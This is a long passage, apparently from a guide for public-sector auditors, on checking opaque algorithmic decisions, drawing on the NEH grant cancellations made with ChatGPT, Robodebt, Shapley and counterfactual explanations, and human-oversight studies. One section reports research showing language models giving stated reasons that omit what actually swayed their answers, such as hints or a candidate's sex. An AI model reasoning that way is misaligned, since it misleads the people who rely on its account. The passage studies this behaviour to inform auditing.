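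The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. The preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

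The Act does not apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such changes, but they have until 2 August 2030. An agency that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 therefore has almost three more years to comply than one that starts a month or two later, which creates a strange incentive to start early.

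The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation, which formally applies from 2 August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems. The exemption for existing systems also seems to cover the right. A tenant in 2027 will probably have to rely on national law and the privacy rules in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### Officials are opaque too

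Critics of the fourth view ask why a computer should have to meet a standard that people fail. Nobody can check whether the reasons a caseworker writes down are the ones that led to her decision, and DUO's officials made lopsided selections without any sign of personal prejudice.

Legally, though, the authority has to give grounds that justify its decision and defend them if the tenant appeals, but officials don't have to report their mental processes. This answers the objection but also weakens the strict version of the view. If sound grounds are enough, whatever prompted the official to look, then a decision that began with an opaque score can be lawful as long as someone establishes the facts afterwards. The view then rules out only decisions that rest on an output nobody can explain.

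A less accurate model could also do harm. If a readable model is wrong one percentage point more often, an office that makes 100,000 decisions will make 1,000 more mistakes. People can find mistakes and appeal when they can read the reasons for a decision, but many tenants never appeal, and the more accurate model is better for them. Rudin's comparison shows when this conflict exists, which Rudin says is seldom the case with tabular data. Where the difference in accuracy is large, an office can still use the opaque model to find cases and have people decide them for stated reasons.

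### A flag, a refusal and a cut

The strict form of the view suits benefit refusals best. The statute lists the conditions, so the office can name the one the applicant failed and the fact that shows it. A learned score is never one of those conditions. Giving the reason also takes little extra work, because software that applies written conditions can report which ones a person failed. BOSCO already had to compare every applicant with the decree, and its designers chose to have it report only "does not meet".

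This view is harder to apply to a fraud flag, because flagging someone doesn't refuse them anything. Authorities don't normally give reasons for a routine inspection, and publishing the indicators can help fraudsters. Rudin replies that people can only game a badly designed system. That argument works for a credit score, since someone who improves it by paying off debts becomes a better risk, but it works less well for benefit fraud. One example of a SyRI indicator was renting several lock-up garages and registering many vehicles in a short time, and a fraudster who learned of it could put the garages in a relative's name.

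A flag can still affect people even when no misuse is found. In its SyRI ruling, the Hague District Court found that a risk report had a significant effect on private life even if no investigation followed, and some of DUO's students had home visits that found no misuse. A sensible rule would let an independent supervisor examine the indicators behind flags and the evidence for them, in confidence if necessary. The ruling supports this, since the State had withheld the model from the judges as well as the public. Once the office acts on what an investigation finds, it must give the tenant reasons as it would for any other decision.

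Almost any reason will pass for a grant cut. "Does not fit the minister's priorities" is formally a reason, and a ministry usually has wide discretion over new applications. An auditor can ask which feature of the project the official meant, and whether the ministry kept other projects with the same feature. When a ministry cancels a grant it has already awarded, she can also check the reason against the award terms, which normally list the grounds for cancellation. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include grants to organisations, so she can't count on having the logs or documentation the Act requires for those uses.

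A ministry can give proper reasons for grant cuts at little expense. Suppose a language model marks 300 existing grants of €40,000 each as outside the ministry's priorities. An official who spends an hour reading each file needs about eight weeks, which is a small expense compared with the €12 million at stake. The two sentences that the model wrote about each project can't replace this reading, because they may have little to do with how it arrived at "No". If the ministry skips the reading, it may have to defend the cuts in court, as the US government did over cancelled humanities grants.

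## Can illegality be found without understanding the system?

On 7 May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* in American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the US government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. She did not have to work out how ChatGPT arrived at its answers. In Australia, a court and a public inquiry had already found a benefits scheme called Robodebt unlawful because of a fault in simple arithmetic.

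### How the grants ended

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholars, museums and libraries. By law its chairperson decides on grants, normally after hearing from a council of private citizens. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff then rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and similar topics.

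On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government before this administration or judged a humanities project. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He pasted each project's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know what ChatGPT took it to mean. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

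ChatGPT returned "yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a whaling museum's new exhibit, preserving old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a series of discussions about Chinese American war veterans. It returned "no" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet with columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. About three quarters of the cancelled grants, 1,057 in all, ended up marked as DEI. Some of those marks came from the staff, so this is not the rate at which ChatGPT answered yes. DOGE kept only about 40 of the grants the agency had awarded under President Biden.

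DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed the signature of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald had asked Fox to spare the projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but told him "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and when lawyers later showed him some, he agreed that they didn't make sense. The letter that McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI. It tells grantees that their project no longer serves the agency's priorities and that they have failed to comply with the terms of their grant, though nobody had checked their compliance.

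### Three grounds

McMahon held that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, because Congress gave authority over them to the chairperson and the president can't transfer it by executive order. The government replied that McDonald had made the decision. McMahon looked at who drew up the lists, who overruled whom and who sent the letters, and called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". American courts accept a claim that officials acted without legal power only when the officials have plainly exceeded the powers that Congress gave and the people affected have no other adequate way to challenge the decision. This ground doesn't depend on the use of software, and would apply equally if Fox had read every application and sorted them by hand.

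McMahon also held that the government had violated freedom of speech. When the government speaks for itself, it can choose its message, and Congress can decline to subsidise an activity. But once the government funds private people to express their own ideas, it can't withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. She decided that NEH grants fund private expression and that DEI is a viewpoint. On this reasoning, the question Fox typed was itself the violation, because its only purpose was to find the disfavoured view. Cancelling grants because a previous president's administration had awarded them was a separate violation.

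On this ground, the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers was irrelevant, so the court did not need an auditor to measure its error rate. The government argued that somebody would have to go through the grants one by one to see which really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that it didn't matter whether a label was correct, because the label led to cancellation either way. The owners of the Dutch house and the makers of a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust therefore had the same claim, though only one of the projects had a conceivable link with DEI.

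The remaining legal ground was equal protection. If the government openly sorts people by race, ethnicity or religion, it needs a compelling reason and must use the narrowest means. Sorting by sex also requires a strong justification. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay" before he turned to ChatGPT. Many of ChatGPT's rationales named a group and little else. When a lawyer asked Fox why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." McMahon found that the cancellations failed even the most lenient test, since a project isn't wasteful just because it is about Black or Jewish people.

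This part of the ruling relies most on ChatGPT's own words. McMahon read the rationales as showing why ChatGPT had picked out a grant, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The finding doesn't depend on whether they are, because Fox chose the search words himself, copied the rationales into his lists and defended several of them under oath.

### "Chosen instrument"

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and acted on the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant for which he had read the rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. McMahon pointed out that lawyers punished for filing AI-invented citations could have made the same excuse,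 but most had accepted their punishment.

This is the most useful sentence in the opinion for a supervisor, because it lets her treat an output that an agency has adopted as the agency's own act and ask the agency to defend it as it would a memo from its own staff. If the housing office says that its vendor's model decided to suspend a tenant, it has described how it made the decision but has not yet defended it.

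The holding concerned officials who adopted the outputs wholesale, and a court might rule differently if officials had examined each answer and rejected some. It is also one trial judge's ruling, which other courts needn't follow. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online database of American lawsuits, and the case was still ongoing in late August. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations, but her order doesn't itself require it to pay anyone.

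### The claim that the court left undecided

The plaintiffs' fourth argument was potentially the most important for auditors. They said that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one individually, was "arbitrary and capricious". That is the test in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on how agencies make decisions. In ruling on this argument, a court could have considered whether an agency may rely on a chatbot's answer that nobody can explain.

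McMahon didn't decide this claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that the orders appeared to rule out its claim. The plaintiffs were also entitled to the same remedy on other grounds, so she left the question open until the Supreme Court settles it.

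Her opinion therefore doesn't establish that using ChatGPT in this way is irrational, or that an official must read each file before cancelling a grant. She plainly thought little of the method, and wrote of an "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of the rationales. But her criticism was a remark, not a ruling, so the case doesn't give auditors a general rule against opaque systems.

### The records that proved it

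The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from NEH, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to search DOGE's records too. It then handed over about 3,700 more documents but tried to withhold 96, which she also ordered it to produce. Most of the evidence that decided the case came from ordinary office files and testimony.

| Record | What it helped to prove |
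|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of project descriptions with ChatGPT's answers | The question, the criterion and how little ChatGPT had to go on |
| Fox's earlier spreadsheet, with a tab of search words | Open sorting by race, religion and sexual orientation |
| Spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" | Targeting of the previous administration's grants |
| List of grants to keep | Which subjects survived, such as the papers of George Washington |
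| McDonald's email of 1 April 2025 | The acting chairman didn't control the decision |
| Cancellation letters | The stated reasons, and a signature that McDonald hadn't typed |
| Emails from NEH staff to grantees | The staff's own understanding that DOGE had cancelled the awards |
| Sworn testimony of Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior NEH official | Nobody defined DEI, read the applications or followed McDonald's advice |

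An auditor can read everything in the table. ACLS, the scholarly association that leads one group of plaintiffs, lists exhibits and videos of testimony on its website, and they make good training material.

McDonald testified that he had set his messages on the Signal app to delete themselves within days, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon criticised officials' record-keeping but imposed no penalty, since the plaintiffs had won without the missing messages and hadn't shown that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. Spreadsheets may disappear too, and the government chose the 27 documents it offered. A supervisor should therefore ask everyone who handled the decision, including people on loan from elsewhere, for their working files in the first week.

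### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. The benefits agency asked people to explain any mismatch, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the agency's computer divided the tax office's figure evenly between the fortnights and calculated a debt.

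Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$150. She earned nothing during the 13 fortnights, so she was entitled to the full A$500 each time and received A$6,500. If she had earned the imaginary A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$75 each time, or A$975 in total. The computer therefore shows a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

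Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it can err in the claimant's favour. For example, a man on the benefit all year who earns A$300 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to A$425 and A$500 in turn, but averaging would put his entitlement at A$500 each time. The method did the most harm to people who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, as many people on unemployment benefit do.

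In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that it couldn't establish a debt from averaged income alone, and it stopped relying on averages the same month. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. Members of a review tribunal later ruled against debts based on averaging, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme.

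The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had to give that money back and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second claim.

Robodebt is weaker evidence than the humanities case that a supervisor can manage without understanding an opaque system, because its averaging method was fully understandable once people knew about it. But the case shows that understanding a system isn't enough. Australia's ombudsman examined the scheme's rules in 2017 and reported that the debts were accurate on the information the agency held. The report didn't settle whether the agency was entitled to claim a debt on that information, and the scheme ran for two more years. The Royal Commission later concluded that the departments had set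 out to mislead the ombudsman, so the office wasn't wholly to blame. Even so, anyone who compared the benefits law with one debt letter could have asked whether the agency was entitled to claim the debt.

### What a supervisor can check alone

The supervisor checks legal authority first, because the other checks hardly matter if it is missing. She writes down the provision that allows the action, the official it names, and the conditions it sets, then compares these with what happened. At NEH, the provision named the chairperson, but two people from another office made the decision. In Australia, the provision required the agency to use income for each fortnight, but it used a yearly figure. If an official can't point to a provision, the supervisor should record that rather than find one for him.

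Next she obtains the exact question the agency put to the system and compares it with the legal test. For a language model, this is the prompt, including any standing instructions. For fixed rules, it is the formula in plain words, and for a statistical score, it is what the developers trained the model to predict. The housing office's model predicts irregularity from other people's claims, while the legal test concerns this tenant. That gap doesn't make the system unlawful, but someone has to decide whether the tenant's own case meets the test before the office stops the allowance, and the file should show who did.

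She also looks for the definition of each important word in the question, usually in a statute, policy or manual. If the agency has nothing in writing, she can ask two officials separately what the word means and compare their answers. Fox couldn't have answered, because he didn't know what ChatGPT took "DEI" to mean. The missing definition was strong evidence that nobody in the government had decided what made a grant a DEI grant, though McMahon didn't hold that it was unlawful in itself.

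An auditor can find what the agency left out by listing the facts that the law makes relevant beside the facts that the system received. In the Australian case, the first entries in the two lists would not have matched. At NEH, the law called for findings about how each grantee had carried out the project, but ChatGPT received a short description written before the work was done. The auditor should then check whether an official supplied the missing facts later, since an incomplete input does no harm if someone completes it in time.

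Finally, the auditor finds out who could have changed the result and asks for a case where that person did. A signature isn't enough to show this. McDonald signed nothing, had no effect on the list, and couldn't tell lawyers why the agency had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

These checks take at most a few days for one system, if the records exist. Because the agency used the same method on everyone, one finding can cover everyone. McMahon let the Authors Guild's case proceed on behalf of all the affected grantees outside the scholarly associations because the legality of the cancellations depended on the common process, and no one had to examine 1,400 projects.

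### What these checks miss

A harmless-looking criterion can stand in for a forbidden characteristic. Suppose Fox had asked whether each project would "interest a broad public", and ChatGPT had answered "no" far more often for projects on Black history. The question, the definition and the list of facts would all have looked neutral. A comparison between groups, like the one that exposed the Dutch student finance agency, would have revealed the pattern. But McMahon distinguished open sorting by race from neutral rules, which violate the US guarantee of equal protection only if officials intend to discriminate. An American plaintiff would still have needed evidence of intent, and Fox might not have left any.

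The five checks can also miss coding faults. The Dutch probation service's OXREC tool had a published formula, a clear question, defined facts and an officer who gave her own judgement. It would have done well on all five checks even though its software used the prisoners' formula for everyone else and the other formula for prisoners. Only recalculating a score would have revealed the error. But recalculation would not have exposed the illegality of Robodebt, because its computer did exactly the arithmetic that the government wanted.

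The checks are also not enough when the agency has the authority and asks a proper question. If a ministry may end grants for abandoned projects and asks a language model which projects those are, each cancellation is lawful only if the project was actually abandoned. So the supervisor has to test the model's answers against the facts, case by case or by sample.

Both cases were also unusually crude. One agency kept a spreadsheet tab of search words, and the other ignored its own lawyers. A government that chose its words more carefully, or kept worse records, could do the same things without a supervisor finding anything wrong in the file.

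## Can an explanation of an output serve as audit evidence?

When a file doesn't show why a system returned its output, the agency may offer the auditor an explanation it produced afterwards. This might be a contribution list, which gives each fact a share of the score, such as "two changes of address: +30", or a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result, such as "with a payslip on file, this claim would not have been flagged". A language model may also have written its own reasons, like the "No" and two sentences that the grants officer received.

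A program produced each of these explanations, just as a program produced the score. So even though they look like evidence, because they are specific and concern the case at hand, the auditor has to ask how each one was produced and whether another auditor would get the same result.

### How a contribution list divides up a score

Many contribution lists use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the facts are the players and the score is the winnings.

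Suppose a simple program scores claims from 0 to 100 based on whether the tenant moved twice in a year (fact A) and whether a payslip is missing (fact B). With neither fact known, the score is 10. A alone gives 30, B alone gives 20, and both together give 60. Separately the facts add 20 and 10 points, but together they add 50, so the method has to divide the extra 20 between them. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the points each one contributes.

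| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets a credit of 30 and B a credit of 20. The credits add up to 50, which is exactly the change in the score from 10 to 60. This holds for any number of facts, so it gives the auditor an easy check. If the starting score plus the credits doesn't equal the recorded score, the office has left something out or explained a different score. (Some tools work on the model's internal scale, so she may have to convert the figures first.)

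Ten facts can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so software often tries only a random selection of them. SHAP is the best-known software for this method, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a model that refused a loan with high confidence. One run of the software put the credit amount and existing credit lines among the main factors. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest, and none of these was in the first run's top three. An agency can make its list repeatable by saving the random numbers, but the list is still only one of several possible ones.

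### Compared with whom?

Most programs can't score a claim with a blank in it, so "with neither fact known" means that the software filled in stand-in values. In the example, it used the values of a reference tenant who had not moved and had sent in all her payslips.

Suppose the office instead compares the tenant with other people under investigation, most of whom have a payslip missing. The stand-in tenant then already has fact B, so the starting score is 20. Adding A raises it to 60, so A gets a credit of 40 and B gets none, although the program, the tenant and the score of 60 are the same as before.

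Both lists are correct, but one explains why this tenant scored higher than a tenant with tidy papers, and the other explains why she scored higher than other suspects. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a Shapley figure "underdetermined" if the researcher doesn't specify how the calculation treats absent facts. An auditor therefore needs to know a contribution list's reference group before she can interpret it.

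The credits also don't show whether A was a lawful ground, since A would get the same 30 points if it were the tenant's religion. The list is also an unreliable test for forbidden grounds. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that some versions of the method give credit to facts the model never uses, so a credit for nationality doesn't prove that the program relied on it. A credit of zero doesn't rule out discrimination by nationality either, because the program may be using postcode as a proxy.

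A list of how much each input contributed to an output can't satisfy a duty to give reasons, which requires a fact and a rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) make this argument about welfare decisions in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They want agencies to state the legal basis for a decision, not just report statistical associations, so that a reviewer can compare that basis with the statute.

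### Six methods, one prediction

The Shapley value is one of several ways to make a contribution list. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Other methods measure how steeply the score rises or falls as each fact changes slightly.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had rated high or low risk. They trained a neural network to predict these ratings from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts'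 importance in roughly opposite order for some defendants.

The methods agreed better on which five facts mattered most, but that is an easy test, since any two lists of five facts out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, where every word counts as a fact, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position, though two of the methods agreed closely on images. Disagreement tended to be worse for systems that used more facts and more complex models, which are the ones auditors most want explained.

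Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to people who work with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An agency's expert may well have chosen the list in the auditor's file in the same way.

### When the explainer has something to defend

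The lack of a single correct explanation is manageable for a developer looking for faults in her own model, because she wants to find them and can try several methods. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that it is a different matter when the explainer has an interest in the result. A bank that has refused a loan would rather not give the customer grounds for a complaint. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and nobody can check its choice against a single correct explanation.

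In their experiments, four methods gave markedly different accounts of a single prediction of one person's income. Two models that agreed on 94 per cent of diabetes predictions could have quite different explanations, even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the Shapley explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random answers. A sensible-looking explanation therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

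Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. But a housing office defending a suspension can end up with a convenient explanation without being dishonest, if it stops looking once it finds a list of factors that seems reasonable.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the explanations. To check whether the explanations match the system, she has to be able to enter cases and see the results, and once she can do that, she can test the decisions directly. This argument is convincing for establishing findings, but less so for choosing which cases to test first, since she can't try every combination of facts.

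### What would have changed the result

To produce a counterfactual, software searches for a small change to the facts that reverses the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that such information may be enough to explain an automated credit rating. Counterfactuals are especially useful to auditors because they are either true or false. If the simple program flags claims that score above 50, the office can say that the tenant's claim would not have been flagged with a payslip on file. The auditor adds the payslip, reruns the claim and gets a score of 30, which confirms the office's statement.

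However, the tenant would also have escaped if she hadn't moved, because her score would have been 20. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset that records 20 facts about each person. If one of the two facts in the simple program were the tenant's country of birth, the office could truthfully tell her about the payslip and never mention where she was born. So after confirming the office's counterfactual, the auditor should test others, starting with those that change facts the law forbids the office to use.

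A true reason can also be useless to the person who receives it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food aid, public housing and student aid. The models explained the decisions but did not make them. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. The model's explanation correctly cited the $100,000 asset limit. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

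In the study, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full, but changing the facts named in 37 per cent of them could not have reversed the refusal. The strongest models did much better, succeeding 92 to 99 per cent of the time on refusals with several reasons, though their average fell to 84 per cent when there were four or more. When Arunkumar V asked three small models to tell applicants exactly what to change and applied the advice as written, the advice reversed the refusal in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

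Checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped to find the bad advice, whereas rerunning the decision exposed it immediately. These refusals were still correct under the rules, so an auditor who finds such a case should criticise the letter and not the decision, unless the law requires the letter to list every ground.

### A language model's own reasons

A language model writes its stated reasons for an answer in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that they match the process that produced the answer.

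In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never sex. After the swap, one explanation cited the older candidate's "life and work experience" as an advantage.

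Newer models also leave influences out of their stated reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5 per cent. A grants officer who writes "we turned down a similar project last year" in the prompt may therefore influence the answer without the stated reasons showing it.

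These models write out their reasoning before they answer, but officials may see only the answer. A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An agency that stores only the answer may be discarding the more informative part.

A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, so the exact percentages depend on the classification method. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that it may also mention a hint that had no influence.

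Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, used a test closer to what an auditor would do. They gave eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts, and asked the models to pick one of 13 financial advisers and name the three facts that had influenced them most. Then they changed one fact at a time to a very different value, ran each altered profile three times, and counted how often the choice changed. In 57.6 per cent of responses, at least one fact the model hadn't named had more effect than the weakest of the three it had named.

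That figure probably overstates the problem. It compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and with only three runs each, some unnamed fact will often appear stronger by chance. In a second task, where the models rated the risk of prompts with only three or four risky elements, the rate was 25.8 per cent. Even so, the models often failed to name the three facts that mattered most.

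### Leads, not findings

There is also good evidence in defence of explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two facts. Five other models predicted the second answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score. They also helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answers, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

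But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to have the car swerve, contrary to that principle.

Contribution lists have a similar record. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models with similar performance and checked whether their explanations matched how they reacted to changed facts. About 14 per cent of the pairs it could test failed, so the lists identified the top facts correctly in most cases. Explanations also seem more reliable over many cases than in any single one. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, the facts that the models named most often across all the profiles were largely those with the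 most effect (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match).

Explanations are useful for choosing what to test. An auditor with 100,000 decisions to check can compute a contribution list for each one and select the claims where it lists postcode as the largest contributor. She then changes the postcode in those claims and reruns them. If the lists are wrong, she loses a little time but doesn't make a false accusation. She can also compare two explanation methods. According to *XALIGN* (2026), agreement between methods is stronger evidence but not proof, and contradictions show an analyst where to look more carefully. She still needs a random sample, because an explanation that leaves out a factor won't lead her to it.

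### What each explanation can support

An auditor may use a list of each fact's contribution to a score to decide which cases and facts to test. The list can also support a finding against the agency's account, for instance if the contributions don't add up to the recorded score. She should ask for the method, the model version, the reference group and the saved random numbers, because she can't reproduce the list without them. Before reporting that a fact influenced a decision, she has to change that fact and rerun the case. Whether the fact was a lawful ground for the decision depends on the statute.

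A counterfactual can support a finding about a particular case once the auditor has rerun it on the version of the algorithm that made the decision. If changing only the tenant's nationality lifts the suspension, she has strong evidence that the office relied on a forbidden ground. If adding a payslip lifts it, she knows that the payslip mattered, but other facts may have mattered too. To rule out a forbidden fact in this case, she has to change that fact as well, and then compare groups to look for other data that stand in for it. If nobody can rerun the case, the counterfactual remains an unverified claim by the agency.

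A language model's stated reasons are good evidence of the text that an official had in front of him and adopted, as with ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants, but not of why the model gave its answer. To find out whether a fact affected the answer, the auditor has to compare repeated runs with and without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the stated reasons, like the answers, can vary between runs on the same input. The auditor should also check every factual statement in the reasons against the file. If the agency can't reproduce the prompt and the model version, she should record the reasons as unverified and ask what facts the official had established without them.

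## Does an official who signs off supply the missing check?

When an auditor objects that nobody can explain an output, the agency often replies that a person makes the final decision. That can be a good answer. A housing officer may know that a tenant's payslip is missing because her employer went bankrupt last month, which the program has no field to record. The officer also has to answer for the decision, since an auditor or a judge can question him. And where a statute leaves a matter to an official's judgement, a program's output can't replace that judgement.

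An official's sign-off does not supply the missing check if he trusts the program more than his own reading of the file, has only ninety seconds for each claim, or has no power to change the result. His signature looks the same as it would after a real check. Several people handled the list of cancelled humanities grants, and none of them checked ChatGPT's answers against the applications.

### How people treat a program's advice

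Psychologists call uncritical reliance on a machine "automation bias". Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in three Dutch experiments about staffing decisions at an imaginary school. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others the same prediction from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

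The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal made officials more careful. The results don't show that officials check an algorithm's advice, because people often follow human experts without checking them either.

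Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system in *"Just Like I Thought"*. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations didn't increase their trust. Reviewers like these will catch only the errors they wouldn't have made themselves.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with advice from an AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

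The best evidence that officials can catch a program's errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied American child welfare workers who decided which hotline calls needed investigation. A software fault had given some calls the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the program on those calls, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account as well as the score, and they were able to disagree with it.

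*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. Before using an algorithm, an agency should therefore have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The child welfare study shows that oversight can work, but agencies should still have to produce this evidence because an auditor can't tell from a policy document whether oversight works in a particular office.

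### The decision that nobody took

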